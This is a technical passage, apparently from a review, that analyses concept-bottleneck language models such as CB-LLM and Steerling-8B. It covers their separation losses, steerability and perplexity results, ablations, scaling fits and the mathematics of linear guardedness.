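The adversarial loss partly conflicts with the token loss. The "sports" neuron can raise the probability of sports words in general, but it can't distinguish baseball from tennis. The unsupervised neurons have to do that, but a signal for baseball also reveals that the text is about sport. Training could satisfy both losses with an unsupervised direction that raises "pitcher", "senate" and "shares" together, without favouring any news category. The "sports" neuron would then raise all sports words, and "pitcher" would get the highest total. The linear layer allows codes like this, but whether the trained model has learned any is an open question.

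A linear classifier can also miss information that a more complex one would find. Its failure to detect the concept is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the unsupervised neurons no longer encode it.

### What happens without the adversary

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on four text datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews and Yelp contains business reviews, each labelled positive or negative. AG News has four categories: world, sports, business and technology. DBpedia has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, including companies, artists and plants. Each dataset's labels served as the concepts, so the Yelp model has two concept neurons and the DBpedia model has 14.

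They scored the models on concept accuracy, steerability and perplexity. Concept accuracy is the share of texts for which the correct concept neuron is the most active. Steerability is the share of generated texts that match the chosen concept. To measure it, they set the chosen neuron to 100 and all other concept neurons to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and classified the text with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. They computed the perplexity of the generated text with the original Llama3-8B, so a high value means that the text is unlikely under that model.

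| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concept accuracy (%)** | | | | |
| CB-LLM | 96.4 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 99.2 |
| Without adversarial training | 96.8 | 98.3 | 94.2 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned Llama | 96.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 99.2 |
| **Steerability (%)** | | | | |
| CB-LLM | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Without adversarial training | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 |
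| **Perplexity** | | | | |
| CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Without adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned Llama | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The chance row is calculated from the design of the test, not taken from Sun and colleagues, and assumes that each class gets the same number of samples. A model that ignores its concept neurons produces the same mix of classes whatever the target is, so averaged over all targets, its output matches the target one time in two, four or 14, depending on the number of classes.

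The adversarial loss makes the model much easier to steer while barely changing concept accuracy. On DBpedia, the model without it identifies the right concept 99.3% of the time, but its output follows a change to that concept only 21% of the time. Adding the loss raises steerability to 76%.

Setting a neuron to 100 is a large change, but its effect on a word depends on the neuron's weight for that word. A weight of 0.05 adds 5 to the word's logit and multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about 150. A weight of 0.001 adds 0.1 and raises those odds by about a tenth. Since the intervention failed so often, the final layer had probably given the concept neurons very small weights, or weights for the wrong words, and was relying on the unsupervised neurons for the topic.

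The model also conditions on the text it has already generated, which would make the problem worse. Once a few words about a company have appeared, the unsupervised neurons can detect that topic and keep the text on it, even with the "plant" neuron set to 100.

Without the adversary, steerability is close to chance on SST2, at least 19 points above chance on Yelp and AG News, and about three times chance on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues describe it as close to that of random generation, which is fair for SST2 but too harsh for the other datasets. The concept neurons still have some influence in these models, but it is weak and unreliable.

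Without the adversary, perplexity is slightly lower on three datasets and much lower on SST2, so the weaker steering cannot be due to garbled text. The ablation of the orthogonality loss in image generators is harder to interpret, because poor image quality may have affected the scores.

### What fluency costs

The Yelp model has only two concept neurons, so its unsupervised neurons have to carry nearly everything about a sentence, from grammar to the name of the dish. Its text is still reasonably fluent, which shows that these neurons can carry this information even when the adversarial loss restricts them. But the text is less predictable than an ordinary fine-tuned model's, with a perplexity of 13.0 compared with 6.6. This means that Llama gives a typical token a probability of about 1 in 13, rather than 1 in 6.6.

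Sun and colleagues call the perplexities of the concept model and the ordinary fine-tuned model similar. They argue that small differences shouldn't matter because perplexity can quickly reach about 500 when a sentence is not fluent. That is a reasonable defence of the AG News result (18.3 against 12.5), but it is harder to accept for Yelp, where perplexity doubles. They also built the model on Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. Across the three base models and four datasets, the concept model has higher perplexity than ordinary fine-tuning in ten of the 12 comparisons. With Llama2-13B, for instance, perplexity rises from 23.0 to 30.6 on AG News and from 29.0 to 45.7 on DBpedia. The two exceptions are the other base models on DBpedia.

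The adversarial loss doesn't seem to cause most of this increase in perplexity. On Yelp, perplexity is already 12.4 without it. On AG News and DBpedia, adding it raises perplexity by only 2% and 7%. The increase on Yelp and AG News must come mainly from the rest of the design, perhaps from replacing Llama's own output head with the two new layers.

On SST2, by contrast, adding the adversarial loss raises perplexity from 59.2 to 116.2. I would be cautious about reading 116.2 on its own, because the ordinary model also scores high, at 84.7. SST2 consists of short, lower-case fragments with odd spacing around the punctuation, and Llama probably assigns low probability to even a good imitation of them. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of quality because dull or repetitive text can score well.

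### Few classes, narrow texts and automatic judges

In these experiments every text belongs to exactly one class, whereas a protein has all of the protein model's properties at once, each to some degree. The largest model in these experiments has 14 concepts. Sun and colleagues note that longer concept lists are possible because a sentence-embedding model can score how closely a text matches each concept without human labels. They used this method for a text classifier with up to 476 concepts, which needs no unsupervised neurons and is about as accurate as an ordinary classifier.

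However, that accuracy depends partly on a correction that uses the review's sentiment label. If a review is positive, the procedure sets the scores of all concepts associated with negative reviews to zero. A positive review that mentions high prices therefore scores zero for "overpriced". The correction raised accuracy by 3.5% on average, but it also caused the concept neurons to encode some information about the review's overall sentiment, which is a form of leakage. A generator trained on corrected scores would have the same problem.

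Each model also writes only the kind of text it was fine-tuned on, and Sun and colleagues cut the three larger datasets to 100,000 samples each. Steering a model trained on Yelp reviews, for example, means choosing between positive and negative reviews, which is much easier than introducing a concept into an unrelated conversation.

Their chatbot is closer to ordinary use. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on two collections of toxic and harmless conversations and gave it four concept neurons. Two detect whether a user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two make the reply benign or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate and steering succeeded 91.4% of the time. Failures matter more in a chatbot than in restaurant reviews, and anyone with access to the neurons can also increase the toxic neuron's activation.

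Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, extended the approach to several attributes at once. Their model uses a concept code to adjust a language model's hidden states at every layer, so other information can stay in those states without separate unsupervised neurons. They asked for restaurant reviews with a given sentiment, cuisine, tense and writer's gender, and withheld half of the 40 combinations from training. On the withheld combinations, their best model got 69.5% of the attributes right, where chance is about 42.5%, so control over one attribute carries over only partly to new combinations.

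Bing and Shao also ran the released CB-LLM for Yelp and reproduced its steerability of 95% exactly. This confirms the calculation, but it relies on the same RoBERTa judge, and another of their experiments shows that the judge's scores barely reflect text quality. They searched for a concept code that their own model's concept classifiers would label with the desired sentiment, without keeping the code close to those seen in training. The resulting text had a perplexity of 432, against 17 for text generated from a real review's code. The RoBERTa judge still counted about 92% of the high-perplexity text as successful, while a second classifier gave a success rate of 50%, which is chance.

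Bing and Shao attribute the high score to a judge that defaults to "positive" when text is garbled. That cannot be the whole explanation, because such a judge would fail nearly every time the target was negative, and this judge's labels matched 83% of the negative targets. Perhaps the garbled text still contained enough words with the right tone. Unreadable text can still get a high steerability score, so the score needs to be read together with perplexity. CB-LLM's 95% on Yelp, with a perplexity of 13.0, is fairly convincing, but its 82% on SST2, with a perplexity of 116.2, is less so.

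## Known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual in Steerling-8B

The fine-tuned text models had at most 14 concepts each, and each generated only one kind of text. Guide Labs instead trained a general language model from scratch with tens of thousands of named concepts. The model keeps the unnamed channel of the earlier designs and adds a residual. Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026 with a short announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen and colleagues followed with a full technical report that summer. The reported results come from the company's own tests.

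### Three parts of one hidden state

Steerling-8B fills in masked text one block of 64 tokens at a time. For every position, the transformer produces a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers. Two small networks, called heads, read this vector. The known head gives each known concept an activation between 0 and 1, and the unknown head does the same for each unknown concept:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h))$$

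Here *f* and *g* are the heads and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each concept also has a learned embedding of the same length as *h*, written $K_i$ for known concepts and $U_j$ for unknown ones. The concept module multiplies every embedding by its activation, adds up the results, and calls whatever is left over the residual:

$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

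The output head receives the sum $\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$. Because the head is linear, the logit of a token *y* splits into one term per concept and one for the residual:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^{\top} W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y$$

In a two-dimensional example, the hidden state is (3, 1). The known concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has the embedding (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, so it contributes (1.8, 0). One unknown concept has the embedding (1, 1) and an activation of 0.5, so it contributes (0.5, 0.5). The residual is the remainder, (0.7, 0.5). If the head's vector for "olive" is (1, 0.5), the word's logit is 3.5, of which 1.8 comes from the known concept, 0.75 from the unknown one and 0.95 from the residual.

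This split is always exact, because ε is defined as what remains of $h$ after subtracting the concept terms. Substituting this definition gives $\bar{h} = h$, as Madsen and colleagues note. Replacing all the concept embeddings in the trained model with random vectors would leave every logit the same, because the residual would change to compensate. The concept terms are informative only if training has made the output depend on them.

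*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version without a residual, in which the head received only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$.

### 101,196 unknown concepts in 256 dimensions

The model has 33,732 known concepts. About 33,600 of them describe what a text is about. The rest describe its tone (about 80), references to demographic groups (38) and categories relevant to AI alignment (8).

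Madsen and colleagues gave the model three times as many unknown concepts, 101,196. Storing a separate embedding of 4,096 numbers for each would take about 414 million parameters. They instead write the matrix of unknown embeddings as a product of two smaller ones:

$$U = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{101{,}196 \times 256}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{256 \times 4{,}096}$$

The two factors have about 27 million parameters, roughly 15 times fewer than the full matrix. The rows of *B* are 256 directions, and each row of *A* contains the weights that combine them into one unknown concept.

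Because the unknown concepts share 256 directions, their sum always lies in a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden space, however many of them are active. Anything that the known concepts don't capture and those 256 directions can't express ends up in the residual.

The whole concept module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters.

### Labels from another model

The training text contains more than a trillion tokens, too many to label by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic pipeline called Atlas. Atlas used a language model to write short tags for 44 million chunks of text. A chunk is a run of whole sentences, about 150 tokens long in ordinary text and 256 in mathematics and code. To produce the content concepts, Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, used the language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.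 A smaller model then learned to assign concepts to text and labelled all 11 billion chunks in the training data.

The Atlas names seem reasonable. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words most typical of each concept. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

The labels on individual chunks are less reliable. An automatic judge rated how strongly the assigned concepts were present in held-out chunks, and the average rating was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". The labels are another model's predictions, although Madsen and colleagues call them ground truth.

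### Four losses

**Concept loss.** A label marks a concept as present somewhere in a chunk and doesn't give its position. The known head, however, produces a separate activation for every token. The concept loss bridges the two by treating the activations as independent probabilities and computing the chance that the concept occurs at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

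It then compares this number with the label $y_c$, which is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 otherwise:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\Big[y_c \log k_c^{\text{chunk}} + (1-y_c)\log\big(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}}\big)\Big]$$

With three masked tokens and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. But 150 tokens with an activation of 0.01 each also give about 0.78, so the loss treats a concept that is clearly present at one word the same as one that is weakly active throughout the passage.

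A missing label is also weak evidence, because the annotator may have overlooked a concept that is present. The formula still sets $y_c$ to 0 in that case, so training pushes the corresponding unit towards zero.

The finished model has a concept loss of 0.002, which is low mostly because each concept is rare. The annotator assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to an average held-out chunk, so a head that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in held-out text.

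**Reconstruction loss.** The unknown head learns from what the labelled concepts leave over. Training subtracts the embeddings of the labelled concepts from the hidden state and penalises the squared distance between the unknown sum and the remainder:

$$\hat{u}^{\text{GT}} = h - \hat{k}^{\text{GT}}, \qquad L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \big\lVert \hat{u}_t - \hat{u}_t^{\text{GT}} \big\rVert^2$$

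Here $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$ is the known sum computed from the labels, and *M* is the set of masked positions in the batch. Madsen and colleagues say that a perfect match makes the residual zero. That holds if the known sum also comes from the labels. When it comes from the known head's own predictions, the residual is

$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}^{\text{GT}} = \hat{k}^{\text{GT}} - \hat{k}$$

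which is exactly the known head's error. So even a perfect unknown head would leave some information about known concepts in the residual.

**Independence loss.** This is the separation penalty in Steerling-8B, and it discourages the unknown sum from repeating what the known sum contains. To compute it, one stacks the known sums for all masked positions as the rows of a matrix and subtracts each column's average, which gives Φ. Doing the same with the unknown sums gives Ψ. The loss is

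$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(|M|-1)} \big\lVert \Psi^{\top}\Phi \big\rVert_F^2$$

where *d* is the length of the hidden state and the double bars with an *F* stand for the sum of the squared entries once squared. Each entry of $\Psi^{\top}\Phi$ measures how one coordinate of the unknown sum varies together with one coordinate of the known sum.

Suppose the hidden state has a single coordinate and the batch has four masked tokens, with centred known values of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the unknown values match these, the product is 4 and the loss is 16/3 (about 5.3). If the unknown values are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the product and the loss are both zero. This loss compares how the known and unknown values vary across many tokens, whereas the cosine penalty in the image generators is computed on one image at a time.

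**Language-modelling loss.** The fourth loss is the usual penalty for restoring masked tokens wrongly, computed from $\bar{h}$. The full objective adds the four with equal weights:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{indep}}$$

The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown head. They have no direct effect on the transformer or on the embeddings of known concepts.

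### Teacher forcing and dropout on the residual

If the output head always received the known head's own activations, the language-modelling loss could cause leakage. Independent training, as in the classifiers of Koh and colleagues, limits leakage but would leave the output head unprepared for generating text, when there are no labels.

Madsen and colleagues use teacher forcing as a compromise. With probability $\alpha_{\text{known}}$, training replaces the predicted known sum with the one computed from the labels. This probability starts at 1, falls to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining, and stays there. Training also replaces the unknown sum with its target $\hat{u}^{\text{GT}}$, with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.5 over the whole run.

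At the start of training, both replacements happen every time, and their sum is *h*. The output head therefore first learns from the plain hidden state, as in an ordinary language model, and only gradually receives the predictions of the two heads.

Since labels cover whole chunks, the substituted known sum is presumably the same for every token in a chunk. The unknown concepts or the residual must then provide the information that distinguishes "olive" from "the" in a passage about Mediterranean cuisine.

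Dropout limits how much the model can rely on the residual ε by randomly setting part of it to zero during training, at a rate of 0.1 in the main run. This makes predictions that depend heavily on the residual unreliable, so training favours sending the same information through the concepts.

### Changes in mid-training

The main run used 1.2 trillion tokens and took 320 graphics processors about 21 days. Guide Labs followed it with a shorter stage on 150 billion tokens, called mid-training, which moved the model closer to the conditions in which people use it:

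- The dropout rate on the residual rose from 0.1 to 0.3.
- Teacher forcing ended. The probability for the known sum fell from 0.5 to 0, and the probability for the unknown sum was 0 throughout.
- Only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones enter the sums, so each logit has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual.

Madsen and colleagues say the last change made both heads sparser. But their settings for the main run already list a limit of 16 for known concepts. If those settings are correct, mid-training loosened that limit, and only the limit on unknown concepts was new.

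In the same stage, the team replaced the independence loss with a two-term version because the original had risen late in the main run. They also added short phases of training for steering.

### What happens without the residual

Before the main run, Madsen and colleagues tested individual settings on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on at most 30 billion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage, accuracy levelled off near 0.31 without the residual, compared with 0.36 with it. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its margin over chance. Validation loss was also higher without the residual throughout training.

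Concept contribution, the share of absolute logit magnitude that comes from the concepts, necessarily rose to 1.0, since without a residual only the concepts contribute to the logits. The team judged the loss of capability too large and kept the residual.

The low-rank unknown embeddings probably made the damage worse. In this test the unknown concepts had only 256 directions, while the smaller model's hidden state had 2,304 dimensions. Without a residual, the output head received only what those directions and the known embeddings could express. The published ablations don't include a model with full-size unknown embeddings and no residual, so they don't show how much of the damage a larger unknown channel would repair.

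The December 2025 post by Ismail and colleagues makes this question more important. They trained models of three sizes in each of two families, with and without the concept module, and found that the curves of average benchmark accuracy almost overlapped. The design they describe has no residual. If the models with the concept module had full-size unknown embeddings, that would explain why they lost so little accuracy.

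Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the ablation, because the finished model had trained with a residual that was partly missing at random and so had learned to work without some of it. A model can also get somewhat worse without losing accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, because the right answer only has to score higher than a few alternatives.

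### Other ablations

The remaining tests of the concept module showed smaller effects on capability. In the table, *n* is the number of known concepts, and "name match" is an automatic judge's 1-to-5 rating of how well the words promoted by a concept's embedding fit the concept's name.

| Setting | Compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unknown concepts | 3*n* and 5*n* | No gain from 5*n* |
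| Unknown embeddings | Full size and rank 256 | Same capability; concept contribution about 0.90 at full size and 0.80 at rank 256 |
| Lowest value of $\alpha_{\text{known}}$ | 0.5 and 0 | Same capability; name match about 3.7 at 0.5 and 2.6 at 0 |
| Lowest value of the unknown probability | 0.5 and 0 | Slightly better loss and HellaSwag at 0.5; slightly higher concept contribution at 0 |

Madsen and colleagues compare 3*n* with 5*n* and conclude that extra unknown capacity brings no benefit. But both versions mix the same 256 directions, so 5*n* adds only more combinations of those directions. Comparing full-size with low-rank embeddings tests capacity better, and there the full-size embeddings contributed more to the prediction.

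Teacher forcing on the known sum has the clearest benefit. Without a floor of 0.5 on the teacher-forcing probability, the model predicts text equally well, but its concept embeddings fit their names much less closely. Lowering the probability to 0 later, in mid-training, did not worsen the fit, which was rated 3.73 before and 3.77 after. The labels seem to matter most while the embeddings are forming.

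Small-scale results like these don't always carry over. Madsen and colleagues also used a small model to choose a masking schedule, which moved from light to heavy masking over training and looked slightly better than uniform masking in the test. In the full run, scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter, which they attribute to the heavy masking. The ablations also used a dropout rate of 0.3 on the residual, whereas the main run used 0.1.

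### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure what the concept module costs, Madsen and colleagues compared four families of model: ordinary next-token predictors and block-by-block models like Steerling-8B, each with and without the module. For each of several compute budgets they trained models of different sizes and estimated the lowest loss that the budget allows. They then fitted a power law,

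$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

where *C* is the training compute. A more negative exponent α means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Exponent α | Without concept module | With concept module |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Masked blocks | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11% with an exponent of −0.053 and by about 15% with an exponent of −0.072.

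Madsen and colleagues summarise the result as "a fixed offset, not a growing tax", and say that models with the module improve at the same slope as the others, but the fitted exponents do not quite support this. A fixed gap would require nearly equal exponents, but the models with the module improve faster, and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap in either pair. Read literally, the fits imply that models with the module will eventually overtake those without it.

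The technical report offers a more plausible explanation. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up the largest share of the smallest ones. The smallest transformer has 9.2 million parameters, and the concept module brings the total to 82.8 million, about 89% of which belong to the module. This model's loss is higher than it would be with a library suited to its size, which makes the improvement from small to large models look steeper. That is a good reason to distrust the steeper slope, but it also weakens the claim of a fixed offset, because a bias that shrinks as models get larger could hide a real penalty that increases with model size.

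The comparison also covers a narrower range than the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues mention. The budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the module and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ with it, so they overlap from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but it has no counterpart without concepts.

They also used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's validation loss. A fit that allows for a minimum achievable loss predicted 2.61, and a straight-line extrapolation predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The forecast is useful for planning, but it only compares concept models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much the concepts hurt performance.

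The concept module's drawbacks are still plausibly small, because the residual gives the output head everything that the concepts miss. The remaining drawbacks are the compute the module uses and any harm from teacher forcing and dropout during training.

### Comparison with other open models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B after mid-training with open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The average covers all seven. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Compute is given relative to Steerling-8B.

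| Model | Compute | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B** | 1× | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | ~2× | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | ~2× | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | ~2× | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | ~4× | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | ~5× | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | ~16× | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

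They describe Steerling-8B as within about 10% of these models on average. The six others average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11%, below them. Individual results range from 3 points ahead of LLaMA2 to almost 16 behind OLMo 2.

Their claim that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained with comparable compute holds for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, against 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. The claim is false for LLaDA, which used about the same compute as those two and scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B.

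LLaDA is the most relevant comparison because, like Steerling-8B, it learns by restoring masked tokens, but it has no concept module. After both models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the gap on a different set of six benchmarks was 21 points (33.6 against 54.7), although the two teams used different fine-tuning data.

The gap probably has causes other than the concepts. The two base models are level on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on two of the other benchmarks. It falls furthest behind on MMLU and mathematics, where Madsen and colleagues had already identified the masking schedule and a shortage of mathematics and code in the main run as causes. Mid-training with uniform masking and more mathematics and code raised MMLU from 29.8 to 46.4 and GSM8K from 14.0 to 44.4, which suggests that these factors had lowered the scores. Measuring how much the concept module itself lowers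 scores at this size would require training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without it, and Guide Labs has published no such run.

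## What the penalties that separate known from unknown concepts guarantee

The image and protein models use a cosine as their separation penalty, Steerling-8B uses a covariance, and the fine-tuned text models use a trained classifier. Each penalty blocks some ways the unknown part can copy a known concept but not others. Examples with a single concept are enough to show which ways each one blocks.

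### A right angle can hide a copy

Let a concept *c* be 1 when present and −1 when absent, with equal probability. Suppose the known vector is *w* = (*c*, 0) and the unknown vector is *u* = (0, *c*). The two vectors are at right angles for every image, so the cosine penalty is zero, even though *u* contains the exact value of the concept.

If a decoder outputs the sign of $w_1 + 2u_2$, a user can't steer it by flipping the known value, even though the penalty score is perfect. When the concept is present, the sum is 3, and flipping the known value to −1 lowers it to 1. When the concept is absent, the sum is −3, and flipping the known value to 1 raises it to −1. The sign stays the same in both cases.

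The covariance penalty catches this copy, because across many examples $w_1$ and $u_2$ always move together, with a covariance of 1.

The cosine penalty can also be high when the unknown vector carries no information about the known one. Suppose the known vector is (*c*, 0) and the unknown vector is (*v*, 0), where an independent coin toss sets *v* to 1 or −1. The two vectors have zero covariance, but their absolute cosine is 1, which gives the highest possible penalty.

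In the image generators, the angle between a known concept's vector and the unknown embedding is also partly arbitrary. The concept layer joins the vectors end to end, so the next network has separate weights for the first number of "smiling" and the first number of the unknown embedding. Rotating the unknown embedding and adjusting its weights to match would change the cosine but produce exactly the same images. The rotation wouldn't change the covariance penalty either, because the penalty sums the squared covariances over all pairs of coordinates.

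Even so, the cosine loss raised steerability by 5.7 points in Ismail and colleagues' GAN ablation. Presumably, it stops the unknown network from learning nearly the same vector as a concept network, which is the easiest way to copy a concept, and training doesn't go on to find a rotated copy. This tendency is useful, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the unknown embedding contains.

Orthogonality is more meaningful when all the concepts share one space. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found directions for facial attributes inside image classifiers. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", had similar directions. An added loss made the directions almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 passes over the data, and they still detected their concepts nearly as well as before. Adding a necktie to a picture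 was then less likely to also add a moustache.

Erogullari and colleagues say that a cosine near zero suggests "orthogonality and independence", but it implies only that the directions are nearly orthogonal. If *a* and *b* are two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the network's internal vectors, the readings along the two directions have covariance $a^{\top}\Sigma b$, which can be large even when $a^{\top}b = 0$. For example, beards and neckties occur together in the photographs, so the readings for the two concepts can be correlated even if their directions are orthogonal.

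Taking the cosine between unknown vectors from different images can reveal a copy. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, train classifiers with a loss that pushes the cosine between two images' vectors towards 1 if they share a concept label and towards 0 if they don't. They use it to make named concepts easier to tell apart, but the same measurement would also test unknown vectors for copies. For the copy (0, *c*), the cosine is 1 for every pair of images with the same *c* and −1 for every pair with different values.

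### What zero covariance rules out

Suppose every coordinate of the unknown sum $\hat{u}$ has zero covariance with every coordinate of the known sum $\hat{k}$. With $\Sigma_{ku}$ for the matrix of these covariances and $\Sigma_{uu}^{+}$ for the (pseudo)inverse of the unknown sum's own covariance matrix, the best linear prediction of $\hat{k}$ from $\hat{u}$, judged by squared error, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] + \Sigma_{ku}\,\Sigma_{uu}^{+}\,\big(\hat{u} - \mathbb{E}[\hat{u}]\big)$$

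When $\Sigma_{ku}$ is zero, a linear predictor of $\hat{k}$ that uses the unknown sum does no better than always predicting the average, $\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}]$.

A stronger result holds for concept labels. It comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept from a network's internal vectors. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that zero covariance between a vector *X* and a set of class labels *Z* is equivalent to a property they call linear guardedness. A vector has this property if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss. Their proof has two steps. For coordinate *i* and class *j*, where $Z_j$ is 1 for members of the class and 0 otherwise,

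$$\text{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

so zero covariance means that all classes have the same average vector. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's expected loss is at least what it would be if every example were replaced by its class average. If those averages are all equal, the predictor has nothing to distinguish the classes by. *MidSteer* (2026) uses the squared-loss form of this result to design steering edits for generative models.

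The result covers only linear predictors. Let *c* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, representing negative, neutral and positive reviews, and let the unknown value be *c*² − 2/3. This is 1/3 for a positive or negative review and −2/3 for a neutral one. Its covariance with *c* is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel, but it still determines whether the review is neutral.

Zero covariance with the number *c* gives less protection than zero covariance with all three class labels. When the labels are three separate classes, the neutral reviews have a different average unknown value from the others, so a linear classifier can identify them.

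### Why a linear output head is a special case

Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure for Steerling-8B because the model's output head is linear. Across many positions, the known and unknown contributions to the logit of token *y* have the covariance

$$\text{Cov}\big(\hat{k}^{\top}W_y,\ \hat{u}^{\top}W_y\big) = W_y^{\top}\,\Sigma_{ku}\,W_y$$

which is zero for every token if $\Sigma_{ku}$ is zero. The unknown concepts then do not systematically repeat or cancel what the known ones do to a word's score. The decoder in the first example, which outvoted the user with a weighted copy, could not work this way.

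The logit splits exactly into contributions from known and unknown concepts, whatever their covariance. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless call linear independence "the exact property concept attribution requires", on the grounds that it makes the contributions additively separable. Zero covariance only describes averages over many tokens, so on any single token the unknown concepts can still offset the known ones.

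It also guarantees little about nonlinear networks. Suppose *c* is a yes-or-no concept and *a* is an independent fair coin toss, both coded as 1 or −1, and the unknown vector is the pair (*a*, *ac*). Whatever the value of *c*, each number in the pair is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so both averages are zero and no linear predictor can find the concept. A nonlinear network can recover it by multiplying the two numbers, since *a* × *ac* = *c*.

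The post-concept network of an image generator is deep and nonlinear, so it could learn this multiplication. Replacing the cosine penalty with a covariance penalty would block the simple copy but not this hidden one.

The same problem arises in text models after the first step of generation. The output head is linear, but the chosen tokens go back through the whole transformer, which computes a new hidden state for each remaining position. A concept that cannot be linearly detected in the unknown sum can still influence which words appear together, and the transformer can recover the concept from those combinations. Belrose and colleagues address a similar problem in ordinary language models by applying their erasure at every layer in turn, whereas a single penalty just before the output head acts at only one point.

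*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes linear guardedness over a whole dataset from guardedness within each group of a task. For example, in the pair (*a*, *ac*), the second number doesn't help a linear model predict *c* over all the data, but it equals *c* when *a* = 1. Similarly, an unknown unit could look unrelated to politeness over all text but track it closely within, say, customer emails.

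Linear erasure is an alternative to a penalty. A penalty only lowers the covariance, while the formula of Belrose and colleagues removes it exactly on the data used for fitting and changes the vectors as little as possible. Erasing a yes-or-no concept removes at most one direction. But Steerling-8B has 33,732 known concepts, and its unknown sum varies in only 256 directions. If the unknown sum's covariances with the concept labels span all 256, linear erasure cannot remove them all without making the unknown sum constant. The nonlinear unknown head would then have to provide the separation from every named concept. It could in principle learn values that are informative and still uncorrelated with all of them.

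### What a trained classifier adds

The adversary in the text models of Sun and colleagues compares the unknown neurons with the text's label, whereas the other penalties compare them with the model's known values. Since the adversary is a linear classifier, the theorem also describes the best result that training against it can achieve. If the unknown layer gives the adversary no help in predicting the label, all classes have the same average vector in that layer, which is the same guarantee as zero covariance with the labels.

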